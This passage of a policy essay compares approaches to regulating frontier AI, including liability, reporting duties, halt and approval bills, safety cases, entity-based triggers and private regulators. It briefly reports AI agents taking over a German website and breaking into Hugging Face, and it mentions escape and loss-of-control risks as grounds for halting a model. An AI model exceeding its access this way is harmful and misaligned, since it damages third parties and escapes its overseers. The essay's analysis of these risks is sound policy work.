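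Lawsuits are a weak safeguard against very large harms because a company can't pay more than it owns. Suppose a company worth $50 billion runs a 1 percent risk of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the company's expected liability is only $500 million. A $1 billion safety measure that removed the risk would be worthwhile for society, but it would cost the company more than the expected liability it avoided. Bullock (2026) mentions a proposal by the legal scholar Gabriel Weil that includes compulsory insurance and would make developers bear more of this risk. But compulsory insurance would probably need the kind of AI statute that Dickinson wants to avoid.

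Existing law may also permit some dangerous conduct. In 2026 Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos Preview model had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws, many of them critical. Winter and Bullock point out that a company could probably have legally released a similar model to the public without warning, even if criminals then used it to attack the flawed software.

Rinehart writes that for existential risks, "detection is more important than prevention". If he is right, that supports at least one new rule, a duty for companies to report incidents, because officials can't respond to dangers that companies keep to themselves. For example, OpenAI's agents took over a German website, and this became known only months later, through reporters.

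Legal restraint also preserves fewer options if Congress imposes it on the states, because they then can't act later as they could if they had chosen to wait. In a 2025 article that Dickinson cites, Kevin Frazier and Thierer counted about 1,000 AI bills in the first four months of that year. Its title says it is time for Congress "to Get Serious About Preemption".

Dickinson's position would look much weaker if an AI system caused a loss that its developer could not pay for, or if courts took a decade to settle who was liable. Such delays are possible, since lower courts disagreed about the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for decades before the Supreme Court first ruled on it in 2021. Dickinson could answer that judges would have moved faster if they had not had to interpret the statute's wording. His position would also weaken if legislatures kept correcting AI laws as quickly as Colorado did,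 because early mistakes would do less harm than he assumes.

### Radical optionality

Winter and Bullock want governments to prepare to regulate AI before regulating it heavily. They assume that AI as important as the industrial revolution might arrive within ten years and that nobody knows what it will be able to do. They also assume that governments will eventually have to oversee it and that building the capacity to do so takes years. Their first rules would require frontier developers to publish safety plans, confidentially report sensitive details to a federal agency and undergo audits. Governments would also test models, hire experts and help companies protect model weights from theft.

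They think both errors can last. A heavy rule adopted too early may be hard to remove, and a government that starts preparing too late can't recover the lost years. They want to shorten the time lawmakers need to learn the facts and extend a narrow rule, without creating a broad rule that must later be cut back.

The plan appeals mainly because it would help in very different futures. The former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner expects the US government to take over development of the most advanced AI, perhaps from 2027 or 2028. The cryptocurrency pioneer Vitalik Buterin wants to keep development decentralized and invest in technologies that favour defence. Winter and Bullock argue that a government with good information and expert staff would do better in either case.

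They also want stronger protection for whistleblowers. California's SB 53 protects employees who report catastrophic risks only if assessing or managing those risks is part of their job. An engineer in another department who noticed a danger might have no protection unless the company had broken a law. Senator Chuck Grassley's federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would cover people who tell an appropriate agency about a "substantial and specific" danger.

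Winter and Bullock say their measures would impose only negligible burdens on companies. They write that a reporting rule proposed by the Biden administration would have required about five companies to each send the government one email every few months. The email would have been easy to write, but it would have contained the results of safety tests and a description of how the company protected its model weights, so a company that didn't already do this work would have had to start.

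The companies' reactions suggest that the cost is small for them. None of the companies the rule would have covered objected to the basic idea, although OpenAI and Anthropic asked for changes to the content and frequency of the reports. Some leading developers have since asked for audits. But these companies already test their models and have large compliance departments. A hypothetical $3 million audit would cost 0.6 percent of revenue for a company with $500 million in sales, but 15 percent for one with $20 million. The claim that the duties cost little therefore holds only while coverage stays narrow.

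Confidential reports create another risk, since a description of a developer's security would help anyone planning to steal its models. Winter and Bullock think most state governments lack the capacity to protect this information and use it well, so they would prefer that a federal agency collect it. California already collects confidential risk summaries, but Congress has not yet passed a reporting law.

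They also argue that governments should spend "an almost unlimited amount of money, effort, and political capital" on the plan. They reason that so much is at stake that a measure is justified even if it has a 95 percent chance of being useless. This reasoning works fairly well for money. Britain gives its AI Security Institute about ten times the funding of its American counterpart, and few people would call that unaffordable. The reasoning works less well for political capital and expert staff, which are much harder to expand. A senator who spends a year winning votes for audits may have no support left for a law that lets the government stop a dangerous model.

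**Will governments know when to use their powers?** The plan depends on governments acting once the need is clear. Bullock concedes that he can't promise everyone will agree on when that is, and events in the summer of 2026 suggest that they won't. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a California official said the incident fell below the state's reporting threshold. OpenAI asked California for a stronger law, while President Trump continued to oppose binding rules.

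Public support may not be enough either. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, reports that four in five Americans, including almost 80 percent of Republicans, want the government to keep AI safety rules even if the rules slow development. But he thinks Congress could not currently override a veto without weakening the rules, though whistleblower protection and incident reporting might attract enough support. Congress may therefore pass the light duties in Winter and Bullock's plan but fail to add the heavy ones in time.

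Governments could also use new powers too early, because officials who have them may see threats that aren't there. Winter and Bullock answer that reporting duties and expert staff are hard to abuse, and they deliberately leave broader emergency powers out of their plan. They cite the Department of War's dispute with Anthropic, in which they think the government misused powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime to punish the company over a contract negotiation. Their caution is reasonable, but under their plan an agency could learn from a confidential report that a model was dangerous and have no legal means of stopping its release.

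Evidence that the duties measurably reduced innovation, such as companies abandoning projects to avoid them, would count against radical optionality. It would count more heavily against the plan if an agency had good information about a danger and the government still failed to act before people died, because the plan assumes that better information leads to better decisions.

### Approval before release and the power to halt

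By December 2026, members of Congress had proposed several ways for the government to keep a frontier model off the market. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed the broadest, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, on September 23 (Barrett 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). It would permanently ban superintelligence and create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence. According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, the ban would cover any system able to plan and carry out actions that could destroy humanity or take control away from humans. People who recklessly broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison.

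The bill would also temporarily halt work on some less capable models. Landes (*Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*) says the halt would apply above 10^25 training operations and last until the federal review process was running. A developer would have to stop work on a new model that used about half as much computing as GPT-4. After the halt, companies would need permits to work on advanced AI. Wilkins (2026, *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*) says the department could adjust the definition of "advanced" as the technology changed.

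Other proposals would regulate the release of models but not their development. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, the revised FRONTIER Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models and give the government power to block dangerous ones. The MONITOR Act goes furthest by requiring developers to get approval before releasing a model. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect turn the Trump administration's current practice into law.

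An approval rule and a power to halt lead to different mistakes when a regulator falls behind. Suppose the regulator can examine 20 models a year and developers finish 60. An approval rule would make the other 40 wait, though most are probably harmless, while under a power to halt all 40 would reach the public unexamined, including any dangerous ones. A power to halt is also useless once a developer has published a model's weights, so it works best if developers must also notify the regulator before release.

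Sanders defends his bill by comparing AI development to racing toward a cliff, where "you don't just ease up on the gas pedal. You hit the brakes". A more general argument for early control is that people can still enjoy a delayed benefit but can't undo a catastrophe. On this view, starting with too narrow a rule is the harder mistake to correct, because no amendment can repair the worst harm the rule allows.

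Delay also does permanent harm. Suppose a new model would help doctors prevent 20,000 deaths a year, and the approval process delays it by six months. About 10,000 people then die who would otherwise have lived. If the process is meant to prevent a catastrophe that would kill 10 million, it saves lives on balance only if it lowers the chance of that catastrophe by more than 0.1 percentage points. A legislature might believe that reviewing a model far more capable than any already in use would lower the chance by that much. This would be much harder to believe for a model that several competitors had matched without incident, although delaying such a model would also cause fewer deaths.

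Winter and Bullock question whether delay lowers the risk. Developers in authoritarian countries would almost certainly keep working, and powerful AI might prevent a pandemic or a nuclear war. The Sanders and Casar bill addresses the first point by calling for international agreements, but it is unclear what would persuade other governments to sign them.

What the law should stop is also hard to define. Some proposals would pause recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, asks whether that would include a company using a coding agent to improve its training software, or an agent that runs experiments and picks the best results. Engineers at some frontier companies say that AI already writes most of the code for their next models, so a broad definition would stop ordinary work, but a narrow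 one might stop very little.

Anthropic has proposed a much narrower power to halt models. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) summarizes a private draft that the company shared with members of Congress. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington to order the halt. Outside evaluators would have to report any such risk to the department within 72 hours.

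One of Winter and Bullock's main fears is that officials could punish a company they disliked, and a judge's involvement would make that harder. But it would also slow an emergency response, and judges have little experience of assessing AI models. Anthropic, which has experienced export controls on Fable 5, has an interest in the design because it would benefit from the draft's rule that no other federal agency could suspend a model.

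Early control would look mistaken if regulators refused or delayed many models while developers elsewhere released equally capable ones for years without serious harm. It would also be hard to defend if the regulator's tests couldn't distinguish dangerous models from harmless ones, because requiring approval would then delay releases without making anyone much safer.

Winter and Bullock wrote in April 2026 that sweeping policies, such as a treaty banning frontier development, had no realistic chance of becoming law soon. None has become law, but by December there were three bills that would let the government block a model, so the political argument for less sweeping policies has weakened.

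### Principles first, specific rules later

In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) recommend starting with a very general duty, for example that developers must reduce the risks of frontier AI to an acceptable level. Regulators and independent experts would closely monitor how each company met it, and the law would become more specific as good practices emerged. They warn that detailed rules written too soon become outdated and encourage companies to tick boxes.

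Under this plan, a developer might have to submit a safety case before deploying a new model. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough. This duty is much heavier than it sounds, because an official who can reject a safety case has much the same power as one who can refuse a licence. Some officials might also work permanently in the developer's offices, and regulators could order changes if a company's practices fell short.

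Schuett and colleagues list their plan's assumptions and say that more detailed rules might be better if some are wrong. They assume that regulators have limited expertise but can judge a company's safety practices more easily than they can write detailed rules. This is plausible, since a reader can spot a weak argument without being able to write a good one. But a company with better experts than the regulator may be able to make a weak argument look strong. Schuett and colleagues propose that regulators ask outside specialists for help until they have enough of their own.

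They also assume that developers can cope with legal uncertainty because only a handful of large companies build frontier models. That becomes less true as more companies cross a fixed threshold. They acknowledge that American nuclear regulation developed in the opposite order, starting with concrete rules and adding broader principles later.

The record of state laws is a problem for this approach. New York's legislature dropped one such general principle, the RAISE Act's ban on unreasonably risky deployment, after Governor Hochul complained that the bill was too vague. Legislators and companies may prefer a precise duty to publish a document over a vague duty to be safe, even if the vague one would prevent more harm.

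The plan would have failed by its own standards if regulators kept accepting poor safety cases, or if the principles were still as vague after several years. The alternative would be more attractive if researchers outside the companies could develop reliable safety measures, because legislators could then write those measures into law.

### Regulating large developers as companies

Ball and Ramakrishnan would apply the law to companies instead of models. In their illustrative wording, a company is covered if it spent more than $1 billion developing advanced general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. They expect the list of leading companies to change more slowly than the technology, so legislators would need to correct the definition less often.

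The best argument for company-wide rules is that some dangers don't come from any single model. A company might own a capable agent that has no dangerous biological data and a weaker model that has such data. Neither may be very dangerous alone, but the two together could be. A foreign government might also steal a training method and use it to build its own model, and a rule about released models wouldn't prevent that. A company-wide rule could cover the company's security, its staff and how it uses models internally.

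Such a company could also report at regular intervals on any new dangerous capabilities it finds. Nobody would then have to decide whether a modified model counts as a new one, a question that has caused trouble in Europe.

Companies might try to evade the trigger by splitting their research spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat related companies as one, for example in banking and labour law, and that evasion would be easy to notice in such a small industry.

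They are more worried that the trigger would be too narrow. If cheap models behind the frontier could help people make biological weapons, they admit they have no very good answer. They would at least invest heavily in protecting critical infrastructure, since strict limits on who may own such models could threaten personal liberty and might not work. Their $1 billion trigger would probably have missed DeepSeek when it released V3, based on SemiAnalysis's estimate of the company's hardware spending. A serious incident involving a model from a company of that size would be strong evidence against relying on this trigger alone.

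The proposal specifies whom to regulate but not how strictly. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention options ranging from simple disclosure to inspections like those at nuclear power plants, and they may disagree about which is best. An entity-based rule can therefore cover exactly the right companies and still be much too burdensome. Anthropic's policy framework of June 2026, on which its draft bill is based, combines the two approaches. According to Baker Botts, it would cover developers of very large models whose yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose yearly AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. The budget test would cover a well-funded start-up with no product to sell.

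### Private regulators under government supervision

Dean Ball has separately proposed private governance, and Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark have proposed a similar system that they call regulatory markets. In both, as Bullock describes them, the government would certify private regulators, which would compete to supervise companies that chose to join. Winter and Bullock explain that the government would license only competent regulators and could revoke their licences.

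Private regulators could pay experts more than a government can, adopt AI tools more easily, and change their standards without waiting for a legislature. The approach therefore suits people who worry most that official rules will stay in force after they become outdated.

Competition among private regulators could also lower standards. A developer that can choose its regulator has a reason to pick the most lenient one, and a regulator that depends on fees has a reason to be lenient. The government can prevent this only if it understands the work well enough to recognize a bad regulator, so private governance still requires public expertise. A voluntary system also has no power over a reckless company that refuses to join, and that company may need supervision most.

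Two signs that the system was failing would be companies moving to the least demanding regulator and the government leaving every licence in place after serious incidents. California's new rules for AI auditors may provide early evidence on the first, although those auditors check compliance with existing law, while private regulators would write their own standards.

### Where each position is broad or narrow

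The table uses the four dimensions of breadth introduced at the start. Exclusivity means how far a rule prevents other lawmakers from acting.

| Position | Coverage | Duty | Duration | Exclusivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing law and courts (Dickinson) | Broad: everyone, whatever technology they use | Narrow before harm occurs, with full liability afterwards | Broad: indefinite | Narrow, unless Congress also bars state AI laws |
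| Radical optionality (Winter and Bullock) | Narrow: frontier developers | Narrow: reports, audits and whistleblower protection | Broad for the light duties; heavier ones only if needed | Narrow: federal law displaces only the kinds of state rule it has addressed |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Broad: the halt reportedly starts at 10^25 operations | Very broad: a halt, then permits, and a ban on superintelligence | Narrow for the halt, broad for the permanent ban | Calls for agreements to extend the ban abroad |
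| MONITOR Act | Narrow: advanced models | Broad: approval before release | Applies to each new release | Narrow: stronger state laws survive |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Narrow: the largest developers | Moderate: tests and outside evaluation, with halts only by court order | Continuing duties | Fairly broad: overrides some state laws on disclosure, evaluation and incident reports |
| Principles, then rules (Schuett and colleagues) | Narrow: frontier developers | Broad at first, then more specific | Continuing, with details that change | Left to each jurisdiction |
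| Entity-based regulation (Ball and Ramakrishnan) | Narrow: for example, companies spending over $1 billion a year | Open: from disclosure to constant inspection | Continuing, with few changes to the trigger | Open |
| Private governance | Narrow: companies that choose to join | Varies with the private regulator | Lasts while the regulator keeps its licence | Open |
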